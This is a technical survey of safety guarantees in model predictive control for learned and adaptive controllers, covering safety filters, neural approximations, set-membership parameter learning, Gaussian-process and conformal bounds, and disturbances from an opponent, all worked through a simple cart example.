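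The search for a backup also has to be reliable. Some predictive controllers draw a finite number of random trajectories and combine the best ones. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that these controllers generally have no proof of recursive feasibility. The sample may miss a safe trajectory, and a combination of safe trajectories may be unsafe, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right.

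### What the filter's theorem covers

The 2018 theorem applies to a machine that faces no outside disturbance, such as wind, and whose model has unknown parameters estimated from data. If the filter's problem has a solution at the start, the system meets all its limits for the whole run with at least a chosen probability. This is the probability that the model's errors stay within bounds derived from the data. If an engineer can bound the errors with certainty, the same argument gives a worst-case guarantee.

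The theorem says that suitable constants exist for the tightening, but Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that their exact values may be difficult to compute. They recommend tuning them and then checking the result against models sampled from the estimated distribution. For a filter set up this way, the guarantee is only as good as that check. The tightening can also be severe. Their formula shrinks the limits at step $i$ by the fraction

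$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how much error the plan tolerates per step and $\rho$ describes how slowly feedback removes an error. With the values they used for a simulated pendulum, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.999$, a 50-step plan had to end in a terminal set about 1% as wide as the original.

Some filters in use have weaker guarantees. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning policy without a filter strayed up to 0.87, 1.54 and 1.91 metres from three test paths on a real machine. The paper presents three predictive filters and states that they guarantee the constraints are satisfied over the prediction horizon. This guarantees permanent safety only if every plan also ends in a safe terminal set.

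### Making a filtered system settle

A filtered system can stay within its limits forever without reaching its target. In *MPC as a Copilot*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2026) add a second guarantee by solving two problems at each step. The first is ordinary MPC, whose plan from state $x$ has the lowest possible cost $V(x)$. The second finds the input closest to the learned controller's proposal, subject to two extra conditions. The new plan must rejoin the MPC plan after $M$ steps, and its cost over those steps may exceed the MPC plan's by at most $a\,\ell(x,u)$, where $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost of the current step.

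After the first step, the rest of the new plan costs at most $V(x) + a\,\ell(x,u) - \ell(x,u)$. The best plan from the next state $x^+$ cannot cost more, so

$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - (1-a)\,\ell(x,u).$$

If $a$ is less than 1, $V$ falls at every step until the system settles at its target, whatever the learned controller proposes. If $a$ is 1 or more, only the safety guarantee remains. A larger $a$ or $M$ gives the learned controller a wider choice of inputs. An operator can therefore start with a large $a$ while the controller explores, then lower it below 1 when the system should settle.

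In a simulated linear system, Yan and colleagues fed the filter a command that would have made one state grow by 10% at every step, but the filter still brought the system to its target. The range of permitted inputs shrank to a single value as the system approached the target, so the command eventually had no influence. The theorems assume an exact model and no disturbance, so a robust version would still need a tube.

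### Training a network to copy the planner

A predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, which engineers often use a network to avoid. They can instead solve the MPC problem offline for many states and train a network to reproduce the solutions, so that only the network runs on the machine. Because the network never matches the MPC controller exactly, its guarantee has to account for the difference.

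The standard solution treats the copying error as one more disturbance. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the input that robust MPC would apply and $\kappa_{NN}(x)$ the network's input, and suppose the two inputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If a change of one unit in the input changes the next state by at most $L_u$, the network acts on the system like robust MPC with an extra disturbance of at most $L_u\varepsilon$. Before training the network, an engineer can then design the MPC scheme to tolerate this disturbance.

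For the cart, $L_u$ is 1, so a copying error of up to 0.03 acts like extra wind of up to 0.03. The engineer therefore designs for wind of 0.13 instead of 0.1. With a feedback gain of −0.5, the tube widens from 0.2 to 0.26 on either side, and the limit on the planned position drops from 0.8 to 0.74. The limit on the planned input drops from 0.4 to 0.34, because the feedback needs more of the motor's strength and the network's own error takes up another 0.03. If the copying error could reach 0.2, the limit on the planned input would drop to zero.

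In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) prove that a network inherits recursive feasibility and input-to-state stability from robust MPC if the error bound holds at every state the system visits. This result applies to one particular network, so an engineer has to establish the error bound again after retraining, which would not be necessary with a filter.

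Alsmeier and colleagues use a version of robust MPC that does not rely on feedback to shrink errors along the plan, so its margins can grow quickly. If small differences in the state grow by 10% per step, the margin after 20 steps is about 57 times the one-step error. They acknowledge that this can leave the planning problem without a solution. Since the principle works with any robust MPC scheme, a tube with feedback could reduce the growth.

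### Proving that the copy is close enough

Hertneck and colleagues proposed a statistical check in 2018. Alsmeier and colleagues describe this line of work as testing the trained network on random samples and applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If the network fails, engineers generate more training data and repeat the process. In 2019, Nubert and colleagues extended the method to controllers that follow changing targets, with a less conservative check that counts the copying error and the model's error together.

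Suppose that the error bound held in all of $N$ independent samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence $1-\delta$, the share of all possible samples in which it fails is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, this is 1.5%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 2.3 million samples. The formula for tests without a failure, used earlier for sealed controllers, is tighter and gives about 0.05% for the same samples. But neither figure is zero, and the robust MPC proof requires the bound to hold at every state the system visits. The guarantee for the network is therefore probabilistic and applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled.

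Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistics with a limit on how steeply each controller can respond. Suppose that the network matches the planner to within $\varepsilon_D$ at every training point. Let $L_{MPC}$ and $L_{NN}$ be the largest changes in the planner's and the network's inputs per unit change in the state, and let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point. Then

$$\|\kappa(x) - \kappa_{NN}(x)\| \le \varepsilon_D + (L_{MPC} + L_{NN})\,d.$$

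For the cart, suppose the error at the training points is at most 0.01 and both rates of change are at most 1. To keep the error below 0.03 everywhere, every position must be within 0.01 of a training point, so 100 points are enough for the whole track. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of states, so a drone with 12 states would need $100^{12}$, or $10^{24}$, points on a grid of the same fineness. Alsmeier and colleagues tested their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four states.

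The bound also requires that the engineer does not underestimate the rates of change. One suggested way to estimate them is to compare the planner's outputs at nearby states, but this could miss the place where they change fastest. Some states may also have no finite rate, because the planner's output changes abruptly when different constraints start to bind. The theorem allows such states if they take up no volume, like a line on a map, and if every other state has a close enough training point in the same region.

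The theorem assumes random noise with a continuous distribution, so the probability that the system lands exactly on one of these states is zero. This argument would not cover an adversary who could choose each disturbance to steer the system onto one of them.

### Looking up stored solutions

Some controllers use stored MPC solutions directly instead of a network. In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) store each state with its best input and the remaining cost. At run time, the controller picks a stored input by weighing this cost against the distance between the current state and the stored one. The stored solutions stay a distance $\varepsilon$ inside the real limits to allow for the difference between the two states.

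If the distance between two states that receive the same input grows by at most a factor $L_f$ in one step, a stored input is safe at any state within $\varepsilon/L_f$ of the state it was stored for. A dense enough collection of solutions therefore makes the lookup recursively feasible. For the cart in still air, $L_f$ is 1. With a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, each solution covers a stretch of track of length 0.1, so 20 solutions cover the whole track.

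In simulations of a pendulum and an unstable linear system, the lookup was 100 to 1,000 times faster than MPC and performed only modestly worse. Engineers can add new solutions to the collection without retraining. However, the theorem assumes that the stricter problem has a solution from every allowed state, so an engineer must first exclude states such as a cart too close to the wall to stop. The theorem also assumes no disturbances, so handling wind would require a further margin.

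A network can also be combined with a filter, so that safety no longer depends on the copying error. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) makes the filter the last layer of a network trained to copy MPC. This layer moves the network's output to the nearest input that keeps the next state in a control-invariant set, which is a set the controller can keep the system inside forever. The paper recommends imposing the same condition on the MPC scheme that supplies the training data, so that the network does not learn inputs that the filter will reject. Finding an invariant set is hard for a complicated nonlinear machine.

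Alsmeier and colleagues mention another combination, in which the controller checks the network's proposals while it runs and uses a fallback from the MPC scheme when a proposal fails the check. If the network proposes a complete plan, the controller only has to simulate it and compare the result with the limits, which takes much less computation than finding a plan.

### Letting reinforcement learning tune the planner

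The third approach keeps the planner on the machine and learns its settings. Like a neural network, an MPC scheme with adjustable parameters $\theta$ is a rule $\pi_\theta(x)$ that turns a state into an input, so reinforcement learning can adjust $\theta$ to improve a score. Sébastien Gros and Mario Zanon developed a version of this approach for robust MPC around 2020. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) lists the cost weights, the horizon, the constraints and the prediction model among the settings that researchers have tuned this way.

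Tuning can recover performance that robust MPC loses by optimising its plan for still air. A learning algorithm that measures the score in real wind can find better cost weights without a model of how gusts follow one another.

The guarantees that remain depend on which numbers the algorithm may change. If it changes only the cost, the cart stays within its limits for every choice of weights, including bad ones tried early in training, because the feasibility proof does not use the cost. The stability proof does use the cost, so changing the weights can invalidate it. If the algorithm doubled the weight on position, for example, the factor in the terminal cost would have to rise from 5/3 to 3. With the old factor, the cart would still stay within its limits, but the proof that it settles near the centre would no longer hold.

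Changing the feedback gain or the tube affects the tightened limits, so every new setting needs its own valid tube. The current plan may also violate the new limits. The controller can handle this by adopting new settings only when the new planning problem has a solution from the current state, and otherwise keeping the old ones, so that it always runs a scheme with a proof.

The proof takes the disturbance bound and the real constraints as given, so a learning algorithm that changes them can invalidate the guarantee. Kostelac and colleagues describe methods in which reinforcement learning relaxes constraints to keep the planning problem solvable. If the relaxed constraints are the real safety limits, a solution no longer implies safety. An algorithm that could set the disturbance bound would tend to lower it, because a smaller bound improves the score in every run without a large gust. The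 engineer therefore has to keep the bound fixed or justify any change to it separately.

### What the guarantee costs in performance

Critics often object that filters reduce the performance for which the learned controller was chosen. A filter changes one input at a time without accounting for the task, so it can block a manoeuvre without providing a good alternative. If its safe set is smaller than necessary, it also blocks safe actions. The performance loss varies widely between experiments.

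*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) tested a learned steering controller for an electric vehicle and found that adding a filter barely changed how closely it followed the path. The typical distance from the path was 0.386 metres with the filter and 0.387 without. The filter rarely had to act because the policy already steered well. In runs that began up to 4.2 metres from the path, it intervened often but did not prevent every violation. The filter checks candidate actions with a short simulation, and the paper describes it as practical rather than as a formal safety certificate. The result therefore shows that filtering can have little effect on performance, but not how much performance would be lost with a filter that had a proven guarantee.

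A filtered controller can take longer to finish a task when the safe route is longer. Yan and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to drive to the corner of its permitted area, wait there and return, while keeping its heading within 60 degrees of straight ahead. The filtered robot completed the task safely for every return time they tried. It was slower than a baseline that switched between two unfiltered controllers, because it needed extra time to turn within the heading limit. Any safe controller would face the same limit, so some of the delay comes from the constraint rather than the filter.

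A filter with a poor model restricts the learned controller more. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum upright without letting it tip more than 10 degrees past the top. Without a filter, it learned to do so after some episodes but broke the limit by a wide margin along the way. With a filter based on ten data points, it moved the pendulum cautiously. After the filter's model had learned from 18,000 data points, the pendulum swung all the way up. The score also penalized each correction by the filter, which steered the algorithm towards actions the filter would allow.

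The nearest safe action can also be a poor choice when a policy has several good options. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) considers policies that might pass a wall on either side. In one simulated episode, the unfiltered policy kept to the side it initially favoured and hit the wall after about five seconds. A filter that stays close to the favoured option may keep the robot on a blocked route. Filtering each option separately avoids this but needs one optimisation per option at every step, so the paper proposes a single optimisation whose objective accounts for every option.

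In one comparison, learning combined with MPC and a filter performed better on most measures than either MPC or learning alone. Kostelac and colleagues simulated a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence, whose flap a controller adjusted 1,000 times per second. During training, MPC calculated a safe range of flap commands for each combination of state and gust, and reinforcement learning chose within that range. In flight, the controller interpolated between stored commands, and a filter checked that the next state would stay close enough to ones already verified. The results are averages over 1,000 runs, except for the flap change, which is a median within each run. Plunge is the wing's vertical movement.

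| Controller | Largest plunge (mm) | Plunge settling time (s) | Largest angle of attack (degrees) | Angle settling time (s) | Typical flap change (% of maximum step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 8.0 | 2.47 | 2.28 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 8.1 | 3.77 | 2.18 | 2.73 | 100 |
| Combination | 6.9 | 2.02 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 3.43 |

Combining MPC with reinforcement learning reduced the largest angle of attack by 24% compared with MPC alone, but MPC alone brought the angle back to normal slightly sooner and moved the flap more gently. Reinforcement learning alone typically moved the flap by the largest permitted step, which would wear out a real actuator.

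These results show good performance but give little evidence of safety, because Kostelac and colleagues do not report how often each controller violated a constraint. Their guarantee is also weaker than robust MPC's. Training covers a set of representative gusts, and the filter estimates the wing's sensitivity from small perturbations while it runs. If the filter rejects a command, the controller applies a cautious default or retrains on the spot, in both cases without proof that a safe continuation exists. The results section also gives no computing times, although speed was a main reason for avoiding optimisation in flight.

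*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports that a navigation network with a safety layer took a median of 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor, and that an earlier version fit on a small microcontroller. The layer saves time by moving an unsafe acceleration into the permitted ellipse without finding the nearest point, since the command only has to be inside it. Unlike a predictive filter, the layer does not search for a backup plan, so a guarantee for all later steps would require an ellipse containing only accelerations after which the robot can remain safe.

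## Does the guarantee survive when the model of the machine is learned?

The guarantees described so far rely on a model and a disturbance bound that the engineer fixed before the machine started. If nobody knows exactly how strong a motor is or how much a drone's payload weighs, the bound has to cover every plausible value, and the margins may become so wide that the planner finds no plan. Measurements made while the machine runs could narrow the bound. The shifted-plan proof assumes a fixed bound, but it still works if learning only rules out values and never rules out the true one.

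### Ruling out what the data contradict

Suppose that nobody has measured the strength of the cart's motor. An input of $u$ moves the cart by $bu$, where $b$ is a constant somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + b\,u_k + w_k.$$

A planner that assumes $b = 1$ can be wrong by half of the input, or 0.25 at full input. Adding the wind gives a disturbance of up to 0.35. With a feedback gain of −1, the planned position must stay within 0.65 of the centre and the planned input within 0.15.

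Set-membership learning narrows the range of $b$. Suppose the cart applies an input of 0.5 and moves by 0.5. The wind contributed at most 0.1 either way, so the motor contributed between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ must be between 0.8 and 1.2. At the next step, the cart applies −0.5 and moves by −0.54. By the same reasoning, $b$ is between 0.88 and 1.28. It must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.88 and 1.2.

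In general, the controller keeps a set $\Theta_k$ of possible parameter values. Each measurement defines a set $\Delta_k$ of values that could have produced it with a permitted disturbance, and the new set is what the two have in common:

$$\Delta_k = \{\,b : |x_k - x_{k-1} - b\,u_{k-1}| \le 0.1\,\}, \qquad \Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \Delta_k.$$

Because the real wind stays within its bound, the true $b$ is always consistent with the measurement and is never ruled out. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) notes that the technique suits noise that is bounded but has unknown statistical properties.

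With several unknown parameters, the exact intersection becomes awkward to store. *Adaptive model predictive control with exploring property for constrained linear systems* (2013) notes that the number of faces of the set generally grows in proportion to time. Later schemes therefore enclose the intersection in a simple shape. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli, 2025) uses a cube, updated by solving two small linear programs per unknown parameter. The cube contains some values that the data have ruled out, but it always contains the true one and lies inside the previous cube.

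How much the controller learns depends on the inputs it applies. An input of zero reveals nothing about the motor, and an input of 0.1 locates $b$ only to within 1 either way. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) proves that the set converges to the true value with probability 1 if the inputs are persistently exciting, meaning that they keep varying enough to reveal every unknown parameter. For the cart, convergence also requires the wind to come close to both ends of its assumed range. If real gusts never exceed 0.05, the controller can never locate $b$ more closely than 0.1 either way, because it must still allow for larger gusts. The controller remains safe even if the set stops shrinking, but it also remains conservative.

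### The shrink-only condition

After the first measurement, the cart's planner allows for every motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2. The extra disturbance at full input falls from 0.25 to 0.1, so the limit on the planned position rises from 0.65 to 0.8. Suppose the planner then makes a plan that is safe for every strength in this range, and the second measurement narrows the range to 0.88–1.2. The old plan is still safe because the new range lies within the old one. The planner can therefore still use the shifted plan, so the planning problem still has a solution.

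This would fail if the range could grow. If a measurement changed the range to 0.7–1.2, the old plan would not cover a motor of strength 0.75, and the planner might not find a new plan in time. The guarantee therefore requires each new set of possibilities to lie inside the previous one. Each set must also contain the real machine, because the controller guards only against the possibilities in the set.

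The planner predicts with the middle of the range, which creates a technical difficulty because the middle moves as the range shrinks. In the example, the middle moves from 1 to 1.04, so the predicted movement at an input of 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.52. But the margin for the unknown motor strength falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so the largest possible movement stays at 0.60. Similarly, the centre of Petrenz and colleagues' cube never moves further in any dimension than the half-width shrinks. They use this to prove that the tube around the shifted plan fits inside the old tube, which gives recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for every allowed disturbance.

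The idea took time to become practical. Petrenz and colleagues recount that early set-membership schemes worked only for a limited class of systems that are stable without control. Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer extended the approach to a broader class of linear systems in 2019. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) cites their theorem that the true parameter stays in every updated set. The planning problem in the 2019 method grew as the controller ran, but two other papers from that year kept it at a fixed size. Köhler, Kötting and colleagues published a version for nonlinear systems in 2021.

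Learning can also enlarge the set of states known to be safe. Petrenz and colleagues store the tubes from earlier plans and let a new plan end inside any of them, or inside a weighted average of several. A stored tube remains valid because the planner built it to work for every machine still considered possible. The terminal set can therefore grow from run to run while the parameter set shrinks.

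They tested this by having the controller bring a simulated weight to rest 20 times. The weight was attached to a spring and a damper, both of unknown strength. An earlier scheme learned the strengths but kept a fixed terminal set. It needed a horizon of at least 22 steps to find any plan, and with 25 steps its cost in the last run was 159. With the growing terminal set, a horizon of 12 steps was enough to reduce the cost to 140, and average computing time fell from 11.9 to 3.6 seconds. A controller that knew the true strengths would have achieved a cost of 135. Both schemes learned the strengths, so the improvement came from the terminal set.

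### When the truth escapes the set

The shrink-only condition makes mistakes permanent. Suppose the true strength $b$ is 1, the current range is 0.8–1.2, and a gust of 0.15 breaks the assumed bound while the cart applies 0.5. The cart moves by 0.65, so the controller computes that $b$ is at least 1.1. The new range, 1.1–1.2, excludes the true value, and no later measurement can restore it. The mistake may go undetected for some time, because an ordinary step in still air, which moves the cart by 0.5, is also consistent with a strength of 1.1. Only a strong enough gust in the other direction would make the intersection empty and reveal the mistake.

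The parameter also has to be constant unless the plans allow for its drift. If the motor weakens as it heats up, the controller must widen the range by the largest possible drift before each intersection, so the range can grow. The proof then requires each new range to lie inside the one that the previous plan used for the same moment, which is possible if that plan allowed for the widening at its later steps. The terminal set must also be safe for every value that the parameter could ever reach.

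Set-membership learning reduces uncertainty about constants, such as the motor's strength, but leaves the disturbance set as the engineer specified it. Because the motor's strength is the same at every step, a measurement can rule out a value such as 0.7. The wind can change from one step to the next, so a strong gust of 0.1 remains possible even after a thousand gentle ones.

### Learning only for performance

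Aswani, Gonzalez, Sastry and Tomlin avoided the problem in 2013 by giving the planner two models, one learned and one fixed with a bounded error. The planner predicts the effect of the same inputs with both, but it uses the learned model only to compute the cost and the fixed model to check that the plan meets the constraints. Petrenz and colleagues describe this design as separating safety from performance.

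Suppose the cart's motor strength is known again, and the wind usually blows to the right at about 0.05. A learned model can include this average, so the planner steers slightly to the left in advance and keeps the cart closer to its target. The disturbance set still runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the limits on the plan do not change. If the learned model is wrong, the cart performs worse but stays on the track, because the model affects only the cost function and the feasibility proof does not depend on that function. The learned model can therefore be a neural network with no error bound, and can change in any way at any time.

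The drawback of learning only the cost is that the safety limits never relax. If uncertainty about the motor forces a planner to keep the cart within 0.65 of the centre, the planner must still do so after a million measurements. Set-membership learning can relax that limit, so the two approaches complement each other. An engineer can use set-membership learning for the constants in the safety model and a neural network for everything in the cost.

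The contingency framework by Geurts and colleagues gives the learned model more influence. The planner computes a performance plan, which uses the learned model and constraints that adapt to data, and a safety plan, which uses the fixed model and fixed margins. The two plans must share only their first input, so after that step the performance plan doesn't have to follow inputs chosen for the worst case. Geurts and colleagues prove that the combination inherits recursive feasibility from the robust scheme. In their simulation of a car merging into a lane, the combination performed better than robust MPC alone.

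### Gaussian processes

Many learned models give a bound that holds only with some probability. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function $g$ from samples and gives each estimate $\mu(x)$ a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It could learn, for example, how an uneven floor pushes the cart at each position. The usual safety bound is

$$|g(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

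where the factor $\beta$ depends on the amount of data and the chosen $\delta$.

*A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) states that this requires the true function to belong to the family generated by the kernel. The kernel is the formula that determines how similar the function's values at nearby points should be. The data cannot confirm that the true function belongs to this family. If the kernel implies that the floor changes slowly over half a metre, samples taken every ten centimetres will produce a small $\sigma$ everywhere, including over a two-centimetre bump that lies between two samples.

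New data can also shift the estimate, so the new interval may extend beyond the old one. An engineer can restore the shrink-only condition by intersecting each interval with all earlier ones. If the bounds hold simultaneously at all times with probability $1-\delta$, the intersection contains the true function with the same probability, and the robust proof applies whenever the true function is inside. The whole guarantee then depends on the one assumption about the kernel.

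Some controllers aim for a weaker guarantee. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to predict a car's path several steps ahead during a lane change, and requires the car to stay in the collision-free region with a chosen confidence. The uncertainty depends on steering commands that the planner is still choosing, so it cannot compute the margins beforehand.

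### Disturbance sets learned from samples

A controller can also estimate the disturbance set from the disturbances it has observed. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) start with a large set that certainly contains every disturbance, then fit a smaller set of similar shape around the samples. The controller enlarges the fitted set whenever a new disturbance falls outside it.

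This is the opposite of the shrink-only condition. If every recorded gust has been below 0.04, a gust of 0.06 can carry the cart past the end of the track. Raising the bound to include that gust may then rule out the old plan as well.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Let $n_x$ be the number of states and $n_v$ the number of faces of the original set. Suppose the disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the controller starts with $N$ samples. Gao, Yan and colleagues show that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the chance of a new disturbance falling outside the fitted set is no more than

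$$\epsilon \approx \frac{1.58\,\bigl(\ln(1/\delta) + n_v + n_x\bigr)}{N}.$$ A planning problem that has a solution now will then have one at the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

In the example that Gao, Yan and colleagues simulated, $\epsilon$ at 95% confidence was 17.4% for 100 samples, 1.7% for 1,000 and 0.17% for 10,000. Because these figures apply to each step, the theorem allows a chance of about 82% that at least one disturbance in a run of 1,000 steps falls outside the initial set, even with 10,000 samples. However, none of the 100 simulated runs at each sample size lost feasibility. A disturbance outside the set does harm only if it comes when the system is near a limit and pushes it towards that limit.

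The advantage is a larger working range. In an example with one vehicle following another, the controller found plans from starting states where ordinary tube MPC, using the full disturbance set, found none. It took 0.24 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.03 for ordinary tube MPC. The disturbance included the leading vehicle's acceleration, and it is doubtful that this is independent from one step to the next.

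### Margins that respond to risk

Li's controller adjusts its margins to achieve a chosen long-run rate of violations, such as 1%. It uses a Gaussian process to search for the disturbance sequences that would cause the largest errors, then simulates them to build a set of likely errors. It adds a further margin based on experience. Violations are too rare to learn from quickly, so the controller also counts the times the state comes close to a limit, and corrects its target for the difference between these near misses and actual violations.

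The planning problem always has a solution only because the solver may relax the constraints for a large penalty. To show that a solution exists without relaxing them, Li assumes that the new error sets, combined with the error carried over from the last step, fit inside the old ones. This resembles the shrink-only condition, but Li assumes it instead of deriving it from the way the controller learns. In the simulation, the margins expand when the disturbances grow, which is when the assumption is most likely to fail.

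The simulation used a voltage converter with disturbances ranging from 0.5 to 2.5 times a baseline over 110,000 steps. With violations permitted 1% of the time, the controller met the constraint almost exactly 99% of the time at every disturbance level, while a competing method fell to 85% at one level. However, the printed update rule lowers the extra margin after a violation instead of raising it as the text describes. The simulated margin does rise when disturbances grow, so the code probably has the right sign, but the convergence proof does not hold as printed.

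### Planning to learn

Most set-membership controllers plan as if their current uncertainty will last for the whole horizon, even though they will learn more from new measurements at every step. This makes the predicted tubes wider than necessary.

In the cart example, a planner can do better without assuming lucky measurements. If the cart applies an input of 0.5, the next measurement will determine the motor's strength to within 0.2 either way, whatever the wind does. The planner cannot predict where in the original range of 0.5–1.5 the estimate will fall, but it can use the smaller uncertainty in the later steps of its plan. It can also choose a larger input now to learn more from the measurement.

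*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) extends system level synthesis, which plans the system's response to each disturbance, by predicting how much parameter uncertainty will remain after each future measurement. The planner also accounts for the same disturbance affecting both the machine and the parameter estimate, since treating the two effects as independent would widen the tube. For a simple simulated car, the position tube had 18% of the volume of a non-learning controller's tube when the unknown forces acted through the same channels as the controls, and 53% when they did not.

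In another simulation, a drone with 12 states flew through unknown wind that disturbed it less at higher altitudes. When Srinivasan and colleagues rewarded informative paths, the planner took the drone higher, where it could estimate the wind more accurately. The typical tracking error fell from 2.5 to 0.9 centimetres.

This controller adjusts its estimate in proportion to each measurement's reliability and rejects any adjustment that would increase a parameter's uncertainty. The new range is never wider than the old one but, unlike the intersection used for the cart, it can lie partly outside the old range, as when 0.8–1.2 becomes 0.9–1.3. The planner accounts for this by treating possible shifts in the estimate as a further bounded disturbance. Srinivasan and colleagues remark that recursive feasibility follows if an engineer adds a robust terminal set and a suitable shifted plan, but they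 do not prove this as a theorem.

The new method was also meant to be fast. In 40 simulated flights of a simpler drone, its median solving time was 5.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 188 and 887 milliseconds for two earlier adaptive methods. All three reached the goal, but only the new method always finished computing within the 50 milliseconds available.

The largest test was a simulated four-legged robot with 61 states, 12 inputs and eight joints whose damping was unknown. The learning controller succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while a robust controller that did not learn stayed stable in 24. The learning controller's median solving time was 16.1 milliseconds, within the limit of 32. The worst-case guarantee did not apply to these runs because the simulated robot had model errors larger than the assumed disturbance bounds. The runs suggest, however, that the gradual update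 tolerates a violated bound better than strict intersection, which could have permanently discarded the true damping.

Srinivasan and colleagues also flew a small real drone 15 times with an initial estimate that overstated how strongly its thrust accelerated it. The estimate was 13.5 and the measured value was 12.26, so the drone applied too little thrust and sank at first. It recovered as the estimate converged after about half a second, and reached the goal in every flight. The median solving time was 8.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

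### Models learned from images

All these methods start from equations with a few unknown parts. For a robot that handles a rope using only a camera, there may be no such equations and no obvious list of states. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies robust MPC to a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the result of each action. An encoder compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and the network predicts how these numbers will change.

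Nobody can derive a bound on this network's errors from physics, so Nath and colleagues estimate one by conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. They run the network on $n$ recorded transitions that it did not see in training, scale each error by the uncertainty expected in that situation, and sort the results. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound $q$ is the error at position

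$$\left\lceil (n+1)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{T}\right)\right\rceil$$

in the sorted list. A new error exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the chance that any of the $T$ errors does is at most $\delta$. Robust MPC then treats $q$ as the size of the disturbance set and builds a tube around the plan. For a 40-step plan and a failure probability of 5%, the method needs at least 799 recorded transitions, because with fewer the position falls beyond the end of the list and the bound is infinite.

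The theorem requires the new errors to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A planner can violate exchangeability by taking the robot into situations that are rare in the recordings. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by recording varied, randomised runs and by keeping the whole tube in a region typical of the data. They acknowledge that the guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

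The safety limits are also learned. A second network classifies whether the robot is violating a constraint from the latent state, and Nath and colleagues calibrate its threshold on labelled images of violations. The theorem states that the latent state stays in the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$, but it does not cover the second network's errors. The probability of a real violation therefore also depends on how often that network fails to detect one. The theorem also applies only to a single plan of $T$ steps and does not establish recursive feasibility.

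Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. The robot had to move a jointed arm within an angle limit, carry a cube below a height limit, or move a rope around an obstacle with two arms. The comparison method in the third column used the same learned model and constraints but no tubes.

| Task | Safe runs with tubes (%) | Safe runs without tubes (%) | Safe and reached the goal, with tubes (%) | Time per step with tubes (s) |
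|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointed arm | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Cube | 94.3 | 30.6 | 94.3 | 0.36 |
| Rope | 100 | 69.4 | 88.6 | 0.65 |

The tubes made a large difference for the cube and the rope and added at most about a tenth to the computing time. For the rope, the extra caution kept about one run in nine from reaching the goal, though those runs stayed safe. By the formula for tests without a failure, 35 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but those trials used the planner without tubes, so they tested the learned model and not the safety method.

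## What changes when the disturbance is an opponent?

Unlike the wind, an opponent can watch the ego, learn its habits and wait for a bad moment. The robust MPC proof applies equally to both. For the cart, it requires only that each disturbance $w$ be at most 0.1 in magnitude, regardless of where $w$ comes from or why.

### A bound covers every strategy

Suppose an opponent, rather than the wind, shoves the cart by up to 0.1 per step. It may choose each shove after studying the cart's position, its whole history and even the controller's source code. The theorem still applies because it covers every sequence of shoves no larger than 0.1. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the opponent intends, even if it behaves mildly for a thousand steps to deceive the ego. A probabilistic guarantee does not carry over, because it assumes a distribution that the opponent need not follow.

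An opponent model does not improve worst-case safety if the disturbance bound stays the same. A guarantee that holds for the whole admissible control set, which contains every action the opponent is physically able to take, already covers the actions the model predicts. The model can still improve performance if the planner uses it only in the cost function, as with a learned model of the prevailing wind.

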